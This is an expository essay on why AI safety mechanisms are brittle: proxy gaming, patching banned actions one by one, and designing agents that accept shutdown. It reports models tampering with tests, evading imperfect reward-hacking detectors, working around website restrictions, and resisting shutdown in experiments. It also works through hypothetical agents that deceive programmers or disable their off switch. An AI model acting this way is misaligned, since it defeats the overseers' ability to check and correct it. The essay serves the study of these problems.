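# Brittle and robust approaches to AI safety, and what counts as a safety guarantee

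## What makes a safety mechanism brittle, and what a guarantee consists of

AI safety mechanisms are meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. They include rules that forbid certain actions, training that discourages them, monitors that flag them, and off switches. A mechanism is brittle if it works under the conditions its designers expected but fails badly when those conditions change slightly. It is robust if it keeps working, or fails only mildly, across a wide range of conditions, including those an adversary chooses. A safety guarantee is a claim that a system has a specified property under specified assumptions, together with a statement of how strongly the claim is supported.

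The word "robust" has no settled technical meaning. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines it as the ability to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when relevant inputs or operating conditions change. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on technical standards for the European Union's AI Act, cites an existing standard that requires a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances, which no machine does. The paper concludes that robustness depends on a system's assumptions and goals. A claim of robustness therefore needs to specify what the system is robust to, such as rain or a user who lies.

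### Where the demand for guarantees came from

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for systems that are advanced enough to make real-world plans and that benefit people without harming them. Yudkowsky thought such systems might improve themselves far past the human level, and concluded that safety solutions must not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information. A solution that relied on either could work very well for a while but would then fail completely.

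By 2010 the aim had narrowed, and Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) no longer tried to guarantee outcomes. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they described friendly AI as AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while it rewrites itself. Inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not show that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but it might show that the computer searched for winning positions and not losing ones. They wanted more than good odds that each code change would be safe, because a self-modifying AI might make a million changes in a row and must avoid catastrophe in all of them. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster throughout would be only about 37%. The paper is a short statement of aims with no worked method. Its argument that a benevolent AI would choose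 to stay benevolent also assumes that the AI can correctly predict the effects of its modifications.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell reached a similar demand by starting from the textbook picture, in which people write down an objective and a machine optimises it. People seldom manage to write down everything they care about. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) compared the result of optimising an incomplete objective to the story of King Midas, and gave the example of an AI that prevents climate change by eliminating the people who cause it. His alternative is a machine that stays uncertain about the objective. His test is to find a mathematically defined problem such that people will be happy with the machine's solution no matter how well the machine solves it.

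### What has to change before a mechanism breaks

The simplest change is in the situation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives two ordinary examples in AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. One agent works with a database until the columns arrive in a different order. Another handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan".

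Optimisation pressure is how hard a system searches for the option that scores best on its objective. Increasing it can break a safety mechanism even when the situation stays the same. For example, call centre staff work faster when they are paid a small bonus for each closed call, but hang up on difficult callers when the bonus is very large.

Growing capability has a related effect, but it works by adding options. A childproof cap keeps a two-year-old out of the medicine, but the same child can open it at seven without trying harder.

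Then there is the effort of an adversary. A spam filter that blocks a particular word works until senders learn to misspell it.

Later modification is the easiest cause of brittleness to overlook. For example, a script might check the amounts in the third column of a spreadsheet. If a colleague inserts a new column to the left, the script keeps running but now checks dates. With AI, the change may come from a customer who retrains the model, or from the AI itself.

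How badly a mechanism fails is separate from how easily it fails. An agent whose connection to another program times out can retry, switch to a different tool, or abandon the task. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes robustness as continuing to operate within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, which allows for worse performance. A delivery robot that halts when its camera fogs up fails to deliver but stays safe. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot halt safely.

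A mechanism can be brittle or robust whether or not a person designed it by hand. KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, learned its play from experience, yet researchers built opponents that beat it. According to FAR.AI's page listing Stuart Russell's publications, these opponents won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by learning to play better Go than it did. Aircraft, which engineers design part by part, rarely fail. In a 2024 talk, Russell imagined an aviation industry that instead bred ever larger birds, and a regulator that refused to certify them because they ate the passengers or dropped them in the ocean. The parable shows why engineers prefer parts they understand, but not that anyone can build a capable AI out of such parts. Hand-written rules still tend to be brittle when they govern an open-ended world, because the people who write them have to foresee the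 cases.

### The four parts of a guarantee

Anyone assessing a guarantee needs to know the property promised, the assumptions, the strength of the support, and what happens if an assumption is false.

The property that a guarantee covers has to be narrow enough to check. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, records definitions of safety ranging from "an autonomous car never drives above the speed limit" to "bad things do not happen". Russell considers "safe" too general to define and wants developers to prove that their systems never cross certain red lines, such as copying themselves without permission. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a formal architecture for such proofs, made up of a safety specification, a world model and a verifier.

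On assumptions the most careful work comes from engineers of cyber-physical systems, machines such as cars and drones in which software controls a physical process. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write *m* for the mathematical model of a system, *x* for the data and other materials from the design stage, *w* for the real system and *e* for its environment. With *u* standing for all four together, and "⊨" for "satisfies", a guarantee transfers to the world like this:

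(*m*, *x* ⊨ *Ĝ*) and (*u* ⊨ *A*) ⇒ (*w*, *e* ⊨ *G*)

If the model has property *Ĝ*, and assumption *A* correctly links the model to reality, then the real system has the corresponding property *G*. If *A* is false, the real system may still be safe, but the analysis no longer gives any reason to think so.

Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. Of the labels they gave to assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, although missed obstacles and misread lanes contribute significantly to unsafe behaviour. Assumptions about neural networks were even rarer. These papers come from fields with strict standards of proof, and less strict fields probably leave more assumptions unstated.

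Strength of support is easiest to see with one case. Suppose a warehouse robot must stop before it hits a person two metres away.

| Support | The claim | What can be wrong even on a dry floor |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | By the equations of motion, the robot always stops within two metres | The equations may not fit this robot |
| Sound bound | The stopping distance never exceeds 1.8 metres for loads up to 50 kg | Someone may load 60 kg |
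| Estimate | The stopping distance is about 1.2 metres | The true figure may be higher or lower |
| Test record | In 400 trials the robot never needed more than 1.5 metres | Trial 401 may be different |

If the support in every row depends on the floor being dry, a puddle undermines all of it, including the proof. Real arguments usually mix these kinds of support. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the contents of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. It lists deductive reasoning alongside test results, comparison with other systems and adherence to recognised standards.

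### A correct proof with a false assumption

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by checking the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the target, and repeating. In the textbook *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved a version of it correct and then tested it. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that the program still had a bug. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2025), the bug went undetected for about two decades. Bloch's own version in the Java library also contained it.

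The fault is in the line that finds the middle, mid = (low + high) / 2. The formula is mathematically correct, but a computer that stores whole numbers in 32 bits cannot represent anything above 2³¹ − 1, about 2.1 billion, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. With low at 1.5 billion and high at 1.6 billion, the program puts the middle at about −597 million instead of 1.55 billion. The error can occur once a list has 2³⁰ entries, about a billion.

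Bentley's reasoning assumes that integers have no upper limit. Its conclusion was very strong but brittle, because it depended on that assumption. When the assumption fails, Java raises an error, while a C program reads memory outside the list, with unpredictable results. One reader of Microsoft's *Does your binary search work?* (2006), a blog post about the bug, commented that his own search did work, in the sense that he had noted the condition as a limitation. This is a fair defence, because the same code carries a true guarantee once the assumption is written down.

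Assumptions about the outside world are harder to list. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, recalls that in 1960 the American early warning system mistook a moonrise for a massive missile attack. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argued that a proof of the program's correctness would not have prevented the false alarm. Such a proof compares a program with its specification, and if the people who wrote the specification forgot the moon, a program can meet it and still raise the alarm. Russell goes too far when he says that systems "safe by construction" would need no testing, because testing is one of the few ways to discover an assumption that nobody wrote down.

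### Worst case, average case and distribution shift

A worst-case claim covers every input in a stated set. An average-case claim covers inputs that arrive with stated probabilities. If *L*(*x*) is the harm that results from input *x*, the two look like this:

worst case: *L*(*x*) ≤ *c* for every *x* in the set *X*

average case: the mean of *L*(*x*) is at most *c* when *x* comes from the distribution *D*

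Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000. Most users will never see one, but an attacker who finds a request that triggers a dangerous answer can send it repeatedly, with a failure rate close to 100%. Similarly, the Go program KataGo was superhuman on average but could be beaten in the worst case.

Worst-case guarantees exist for some neural networks. *Science of Safe AI* cites ACAS Xu, a family of networks that helps unmanned aircraft avoid mid-air collisions with other aircraft. Verification tools can formally check how these networks behave. But the tools scale badly, and a worst-case claim covers only the inputs in the set *X*. In computer vision, researchers often let *X* contain every image within a small numerical distance of the original, whereas the disturbances that matter in practice include rain and fog. Participants in the workshop also worried that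 exaggerating the worst case makes systems overcautious and therefore less safe. For example, a car that brakes for every shadow is more likely to be hit from behind.

Average-case claims depend on *D*, so they are vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system met in training or testing and those it meets later. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes four forms, illustrated here with a filter for harmful requests. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not, as when users start writing in slang. In label shift, the same kinds of request arrive in new proportions. In concept drift, the right answer changes, as when a request that was harmless last year has become dangerous. In adversarial shift, users word their requests to get past the filter.

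Label shift, here a change in the share of requests that are harmful, can make a filter much less useful even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If one request in ten is harmful, 69% of the requests it flags are harmful. If one in a hundred is harmful, that figure drops to 17%, and the staff who review the flagged requests may well stop taking them seriously.

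Li and colleagues use "no distribution shift" as their model example of an assumption. Engineers rely on it when they monitor a running system with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past data to set limits on future error. They can test for a shift, and if they find one, they should stop trusting the stated confidence.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Part of the effect is statistical. Suppose a system scores options on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, and each score equals the option's true value plus an independent error. If true value and error both follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one, then on average half of any score is error. A system that picks the best-scoring of 10 options gets a score of about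 2.2 and a true value of about 1.1. With 1,000 options, the score rises to about 4.6 and the true value to about 2.3. More search still helps here, but the gap between score and true value roughly doubles.

The problem is worse when some options raise the score by destroying the value, as hanging up on callers does. A strong search finds these options, which a weak one would rarely reach, and selects them because they score best. Penalising each one tends to move the bad behaviour elsewhere. The system's own search then causes a distribution shift, because it moves beyond the ordinary options against which the designers checked the proxy.

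### General guarantees later, or rough methods now

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It describes a trade-off between approaches that could provide more robust and general theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time, and ad hoc, empirical approaches that are imperfect but ready sooner. Because Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, they concentrate on measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods, and they layer these measures so that if one fails, another can still prevent harm.

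Shah and colleagues also write that their approach "does not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable AI systems". Yudkowsky's 2001 rule forbids such an approach. The disagreement depends on their stated assumption of approximate continuity, which is that general capabilities will not make large jumps while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If that holds, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of systems and repair them before the next. Progress could still be fast in calendar time, so the repairs might have to happen very quickly, and Shah and colleagues expect that AI may then have to take over part of the safety work. If AI instead went in a single jump from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think a major unforeseen problem would be very likely. Holding out for a general guarantee also rests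 on an assumption, namely that developers will wait for it.

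## Why banning bad actions one by one fails

After an AI system does something harmful, forbidding that action or subtracting points for it often fails to prevent similar harm, because the system chose the action for its high score and similar actions usually score nearly as well. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a website of articles about AI alignment, gives the problem its name.

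### How the argument works

Suppose an agent scores every plan it can think of and picks the highest-scoring one, *X*. People find *X* harmful, so they add a penalty for any plan that fits their description of *X*. The agent then picks the highest-scoring remaining plan. Whatever made *X* score well still counts, so the new choice is likely to be a similar plan that falls just outside the description.

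Sometimes the new choice is harmless, and the designers believe they have fixed the fault. But if the agent later gains knowledge or computing power, new plans become available to it, and one of them may closely resemble *X*.

Arbital illustrates this with an AI that maximises human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. When it becomes able to plan further, it considers giving people heroin, and the programmers penalise that. It then considers cocaine, so they penalise every prohibited drug, and it starts planning research into a new drug. They penalise drugging people by force, and it plans an advertising campaign for heroin. The programmers are lucky, because they see each plan in advance and the AI lets them edit its goals. The story ends when the AI becomes too capable for anyone to edit it against its will.

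The argument has three preconditions:

- The agent chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search that would find the relative of *X* for the same reason that it found *X*.
- The set of options is so rich that nobody can be sure of having described all the relatives.
- The designers have no complete description of what they value in that setting.

Tic-tac-toe has few options, so designers who forbid the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none has the same effect. Chess has far too many options to check this way, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching its criteria for a good position. An AI that runs errands in the real world has a large and varied set of options and no exact definition of success.

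Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a problem patch-resistant if most simple solutions fail to resolve it and make it reappear somewhere else. Such a problem may still have a solution, but probably not a simple one. One source of patch resistance is that some strategies, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. If designers penalise an AI for disabling its off switch, it may let the switch work and then restart itself. The other source is that the behaviour people want takes a very long description. An AI that maximises smiles might pin people's lips into place, and one that maximises pleasure might drug them. The two sources need different remedies, because more information about human values would help with the second but would not by itself remove the advantage of staying switched on.

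### A worked example

Suppose a housing company uses an AI to manage repairs and scores it by the number of requests it closes each week. The true value of its work is the benefit to tenants, measured on an arbitrary scale.

| Plan | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A. Close requests without sending anyone | 95 | −60 |
| B. Mark requests as duplicates of one another | 90 | −55 |
| C. Repair neighbouring homes on one trip | 60 | 50 |
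| D. Repair homes in the order of the requests | 50 | 40 |
| E. Repair emergencies only | 20 | 25 |

The AI picks plan A. The company subtracts 100 points from A's score, which lowers it to −5, and the AI switches to plan B, which is hardly better for tenants (−55 instead of −60). The company then subtracts 100 points from B's score too, and the AI switches to plan C, which is the best of the five for tenants.

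Then an upgrade lets the AI consider two more plans. Plan F, to knock once and close the request if nobody answers, has a proxy score of 85 and a true value of −50. Plan G, to replace old boilers before they break down, has a proxy score of 40 and a true value of 80. The AI picks F. The company can penalise F too, but such penalties only rule out bad plans and don't identify good ones. None of them will lead the AI to G, because the score gives no credit for preventing a request.

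The number of bans needed also grows with the number of plans the system considers. If one plan in a hundred is harmful and outscores every honest plan, a system that considers 100 plans needs one ban, and a system that considers 10,000 needs a hundred. A broader rule, such as a ban on closing any request while the fault remains, would cover A, B and F together. But someone then has to check whether the fault remains, and the AI gains by fooling that check.

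### When the objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about objectives that omit some of what people value. Its model describes the world by *L* quantities that people want more of. Resources are limited, so past some point the machine can raise one quantity only by lowering another. The machine's objective includes only *J* of these quantities, where *J* < *L*, and rises with each one it includes.

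Write *U*(*s*) for the value to people of a state of the world *s*, and *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 for the limit on resources. The theorem has two conditions. One is that this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every number *u*:

{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

The first condition is compactness, which loosely means that if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than *u*. The second is that at least one omitted quantity can fall low enough. When both hold, fully optimising the incomplete objective eventually brings the value to people down to *u* or below, however low *u* is. This is true for every optimisation method and every choice of included quantities. Compactness is also necessary, because without it some incomplete objectives escape the guarantee of loss.

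One of their examples is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value to people is the sum of these four quantities, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at 3, 4, 6 and 6, a total of 19, and its objective includes only the first two. As it raises those two, it may pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which gives the highest possible total, 20. It ends near 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of about 14. In that case people gain at first and lose later, and a short trial would show only the gain. The total stops falling at about 14 because in this example negative quantities use up resources too. In the theorem, lowering an omitted quantity always frees resources, so the machine keeps lowering it.

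A penalty that adds one more quantity to the objective raises *J* by one, but the theorem still applies as long as *J* is less than *L*. The theorem applies less clearly to a ban on one particular plan, because the proof assumes a continuous objective that increases with every quantity it includes. The theorem also gives no timescale for the harm, so a system that stops early may do none.

One of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to have the machine leave unchanged every quantity its objective omits. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain. But the machine would have to protect things that nobody has listed, and they expect this to be hard to do robustly.

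Alternatively, people can update the objective at regular intervals. If the machine may waste resources, the best worst-case choice is to switch it off at once. If it gives up omitted quantities only to raise included ones, updating works. People put the quantities that currently matter most to them into the objective, let the machine make a small improvement, and choose again. The machine must change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not hinder the updates. With both remedies and some further assumptions about the shape of *U* and *C*, the process reaches the best possible state.

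Regular updating is a kind of patching, so the theorem does not rule out patching that is fast enough. Google DeepMind's plan also relies on patching quickly enough.

### Would anyone build such a system?

In the comments on the Arbital entry, alignment researcher Paul Christiano largely agreed with the argument but drew a narrower conclusion. He wrote that a system that maximises an explicit goal, with penalties added by hand, "looks totally doomed" for many reasons, so reasonable people would mostly explore other designs. On this reading, the argument rules out one way of building AI but has little bearing on other designs.

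Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano differed on whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich set of options. He expected that such agents would, and guessed that Christiano would disagree and point to "approval agents", which choose the action a human overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that these would also turn out to maximise something once somebody worked out the design in detail.

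Developers have since built systems much like the ones Christiano thought they would avoid. Reinforcement learning is now a standard step in making language models. The model tries many outputs, and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. The simplest way to discourage cheating is to subtract reward when a monitor detects it. The finished model need not pursue any explicit goal, because the training procedure itself searches for high-reward outputs. Christiano's point still holds for a system that involves no such search in training or in use.

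### What happens after a patch

An early case is Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used in the early 1980s to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep a minimum share of its tonnage away from the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko's design used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The rules allowed this, but players had only ever done it in desperation near the end of a battle. For 1982 the organisers changed the rules to make swapping take longer. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole involved a damaged ship sinking itself to avoid making the whole fleet less agile. This account comes only from the program's author, and the organisers were patching the game, not the program. The case still meets the preconditions, because the rules left out what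 the organisers wanted from a battle.

Researchers can now test the argument in controlled experiments. In *Steering RL Training*, an experiment from December 2025, a small language model earned reward for solving programming problems but could also earn it by tampering with the tests. After training, it exploited this loophole in about 79% of its answers. When the researchers used a perfect detector to penalise every exploit, the rate fell to about 0%. This agrees with the argument, because a perfect detector amounts to a complete description of the only exploit available.

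Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that when realistic detectors triggered penalties, most runs still exploited the reward in forms that the detector missed. Simulated detectors that made mistakes at random did as well or better, even at lower accuracy. Suppose an exploit earns 3.5 points, and a detector that is right 90% of the time takes 3 of them away. If its mistakes are random, the exploit is worth 0.8 points on average, less than the roughly 1.25 points for an honest attempt. But if the detector consistently misses one form of the exploit, the model can learn to use that form and keep all 3.5 points. Better detector design helped substantially, though Wong and colleagues conclude that no method removed the exploits completely without reducing performance somewhat.

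*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of patching one exploit after another. The researchers built 72 simulated settings in which a model writes plans under a set of rules, such as those for airline tickets or drug patents, and earns reward for good results. For 32 of these, they took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Nobody asked the model to look for loopholes. Each time it exploited one, the researchers added a written patch to the rules, and a plan that broke a patch earned nothing. The model rediscovered the loopholes behind 61% of the removed amendments.

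Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes by factors from 0 to 20. Larger penalties delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model found. When they extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five settings, the model found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes per setting, and new ones kept appearing throughout. Many later plans followed the wording of the patches but kept the mechanism the patches were meant to stop. The patches had some effect, since scores in four of the five settings peaked early and then declined.

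These results come from a simulator in which language models wrote the patches and judged the matches. Many of the patches were poor because they covered the visible way of scoring points but missed the underlying mechanism. Human regulators patch in a similar way. In the drug patent setting, the simulator's first patches followed the order of the real American reforms of 2003 and 2013, and later ones resembled bills that Congress has not passed.

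Other studies found that patching can succeed. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a test environment for AI agents, describes a model that learned to fool the automatic grader during training. Adding one general check stopped this. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) examines patches to rubrics, the lists of criteria by which a model grades answers. After the first patch to a rubric, an adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, or 84%. But over repeated rewrites, the exploits' average scoring advantage over an honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01 on the study's scale. Even then, the honest answer scored higher on only a third of the tasks.

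How well a patch holds depends heavily on the system's design. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) patched the graders of several AI benchmarks and then attacked them again. Almost every patch stopped the original exploit. Benchmarks that kept the agent well isolated from the grader stayed secure, but where the two ran in the same process, new attacks easily got around the patch. Stopping the original exploit is therefore weak evidence that a patch has worked, because patches did this in both kinds of benchmark.

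### Learning from the pattern of patches

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, proposed having AI systems learn from the patches. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and later a red one, and each time the owner adds a rule. Armstrong's idea is for the robot to treat the rules as examples and infer from them that it should not break any vases. With enough varied examples, it might work out restrictions that nobody had written down. Armstrong left open whether this is possible, and whether the system might learn to manipulate people instead.

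The proposal works best when the intended rule is also the simplest one that fits. "Do not break vases", for example, is simpler than a list of colours. But if people reward a machine by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" fits every example at least as well as "do what people want", and it is simpler. Arbital raises the related objection that human values vary in so many independent ways that labelled examples are unlikely to cover them all.

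The experiments by Liu and colleagues are only partly relevant to the proposal. Their models were shown every earlier patch and still interpreted the patches narrowly, but the reward favoured narrow interpretation, and Armstrong's robot would have no such incentive. A more worrying result is that when the researchers asked a model directly whether its own plans were exploitative, it recognised only 37% of the loopholes on average. A system that cannot recognise a loophole when asked will also struggle to infer the purpose behind a set of patches.

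### Allowing only approved actions

Arbital recommends replacing the list of bans with a list of approved kinds of strategy, and letting the AI use only those. If the designers forget to list something, the AI becomes less useful, instead of being free to take a harmful action they forgot to ban. The housing company's AI would never have tried plan F, but it would not have tried plan G either until somebody thought of approving it.

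Approving each action individually does not mean approving every combination. Just 20 approved actions can form 3.2 million sequences of five, far too many for people to review. Liu and colleagues warn that an agent's plan may become harmful only when a model combines several actions that the rules permit individually.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report a partial test in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They first moved automatic graders, which decide whether an AI agent has completed a task, into separate environments and let through only the files on an approved list. Then one model repeatedly searched for exploits while another repaired them. The table gives the share of attempts across 102 tasks in which Claude Opus 5, a stronger model that took no part in the repairs, cheated successfully.

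| What the attacker knows | Original grader | Approved list only | List and repeated repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the grader's code | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Can read the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The approved list alone more than halved the success of an attacker that could not see the grader, but it hardly affected one that could. The list controls which files pass, but not what they contain. The initial list was also a weak version of the idea because it was deliberately broad and typically covered the agent's whole working folder. Some of the later repairs narrowed it. The extra security had little effect on honest work here, as Opus 5 completed 91.2% of its honest attempts after the repairs, compared with 93.1% before.

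Restrictions also failed in Anthropic's own work with its Claude models. In October 2026 the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on cases in which Claude had acted on real websites in unintended ways. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as given. This is to be expected if a restriction closes one route to a goal but leaves the goal in place, although these incidents don't show how often models do stop.

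Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that, to address the cause, the company is removing or fixing training environments that rewarded models for getting around restrictions. Its new detection and blocking tools stopped all of the reported cases in tests, but known cases are the easiest for a patch to stop. Anthropic has also restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards are reliable. This rules out a whole category of actions at once, but the company has had to drop some public evaluations or move them offline.

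## Designing an agent to accept being shut down

When bans and patches fail, people can still switch a system off, provided it doesn't stop them. Several researchers have tried to design agents whose goals give them no reason to interfere with shutdown. Shutdown is a good test case for hand-designed safety because the whole problem can be stated in a few lines of mathematics, which show the conditions under which a design works.

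### Why an ordinary goal is a reason to avoid shutdown

Suppose an AI runs a warehouse and maximises the number of orders it ships. It ships nothing while it is off, so plans that keep it running usually score higher, even if it has no survival instinct. Telling it that its operators want to stop it doesn't help, because its score counts only orders. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) makes the same argument about changes to the goal. An agent that maximises one thing gives a low rating to a future in which it maximises something else, so it can gain by deceiving programmers who plan to change it.

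The philosopher Elliott Thornley turned the argument into a theorem in *The shutdown problem* (2024). Its six assumptions include that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it doesn't intrinsically care whether it has tampered with the off button. Such an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, and will reliably cause one if it prefers what it expects to follow a press. It leaves the button alone only if it is exactly indifferent between the two, and a small change in its prospects ends that indifference.

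Experiments with language models give the argument some support. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes one in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. But when researchers at Google DeepMind later told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared, so unclear instructions probably explain much of the earlier resistance.

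Soares and colleagues want an agent that never has an incentive to block the shutdown button or deceive its programmers. They reject the obvious patch, subtracting points for either behavior, for much the same reason that bans fail in general. They compare it to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

### The 2015 requirements

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it builds new systems or rewrites itself. For the narrower problem of shutdown, they look for a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, with these properties:

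1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to do so.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects it pursues its normal goal.

The second and third requirements are hard to meet together, because a reward large enough to make the agent accept shutdown may also lead it to seek shutdown.

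### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed making the agent value shutdown and continued operation equally. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very intelligent AI would take control of the detonator first. If it valued the explosion exactly as much as its absence, seizing the detonator would only complicate its plans.

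In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent takes an action *a*₁, observes *o*, which includes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes an action *a*₂. The programmers supply a normal utility function *U*<sub>N</sub> and a shutdown utility function *U*<sub>S</sub>, which rewards shutting down. The agent maximises this combination:

no press: *U* = *U*<sub>N</sub>(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂)

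press: *U* = *U*<sub>S</sub>(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) + *f*(*a*₁)

The correcting term is

*f*(*a*₁) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press; *a*₁] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press; *a*₁]

where E means the expected value. The first part pays the agent what it would have expected to earn if nobody had pressed the button. The second part takes away what it expects to earn from *U*<sub>S</sub> after a press.

Suppose the warehouse AI can work normally, hide a fault so that its operators are less likely to stop it, or fake a fault so that they are more likely to. The AI loses one unit of value if it hides or fakes a fault.

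| First action | Value if no press | Chance of a press | Expected value, shutdown worth 2 | Expected value, shutdown worth 20 | Expected value with correcting term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 50% | 6.0 | 15.0 | 10 |
| Hide a fault | 9 | 10% | 8.3 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Fake a fault | 9 | 90% | 2.7 | 18.9 | 9 |

Without a correction, the AI hides the fault if the reward for shutdown is small and fakes a fault if the reward is large. With the correction, it works normally. The correcting term for working normally is 10 − 2 = 8, which makes that action worth 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. If someone does press it, shutting down earns 2 + 8 = 10, while refusing earns only 0 + 8 = 8 because *U*<sub>S</sub> scores refusal at 0.

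A fixed shutdown reward of 10 would also have worked here. But if a new contract raised the value of normal work to 30, the AI would go back to hiding faults (27.1 against 20). The correcting term, unlike a fixed reward, adjusts as the AI's prospects change.

Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down after the button is pressed and that it will not give up any normal value to make a press more or less likely.

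### What the correction breaks

The same proof shows that, until the agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it plans exactly like an agent that pursues *U*<sub>N</sub> and is certain that nobody will press the button.

Such an agent has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the warehouse AI can build robots that obey the stop signal, for a value of 9.9, or robots that ignore it, for a value of 10, and that *U*<sub>S</sub> scores a shutdown with runaway robots at −1,000. The correcting term for the disobedient robots is then 10 + 1,000 = 1,010, which brings the value after a press back up to 10. The AI builds the disobedient robots to gain 0.1, because the correction cancels any loss from damaging its own off switch. It therefore fails the fourth requirement completely. Armstrong expected a self-improving AI to keep the correction in its successors, but warned that this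 was not automatically true.

The agent also has a reason to press the button after bad luck. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. If the agent first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same amount when the arm presses the button. The agent therefore builds the arm, and by the same logic it might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down unless it gets the best outcome. It also has an incentive to disable anything that would shut it down after good news, possibly including its operators' habits.

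The theorem correctly shows that the agent will not give up utility to change the chance of a press. This is weaker than the second and third requirements, because the agent can build the arm without losing any utility by its own calculation. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) constructs agents that meet all five requirements and a sixth. Its review of related work also mentions an agent that provably meets them all but is still less corrigible than people would like, so the list may be incomplete.

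Writing *U*<sub>S</sub> is a separate problem. If an AI is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every machine at once might endanger people nearby, while dismantling the site safely might require parts of the AI to keep running for days.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

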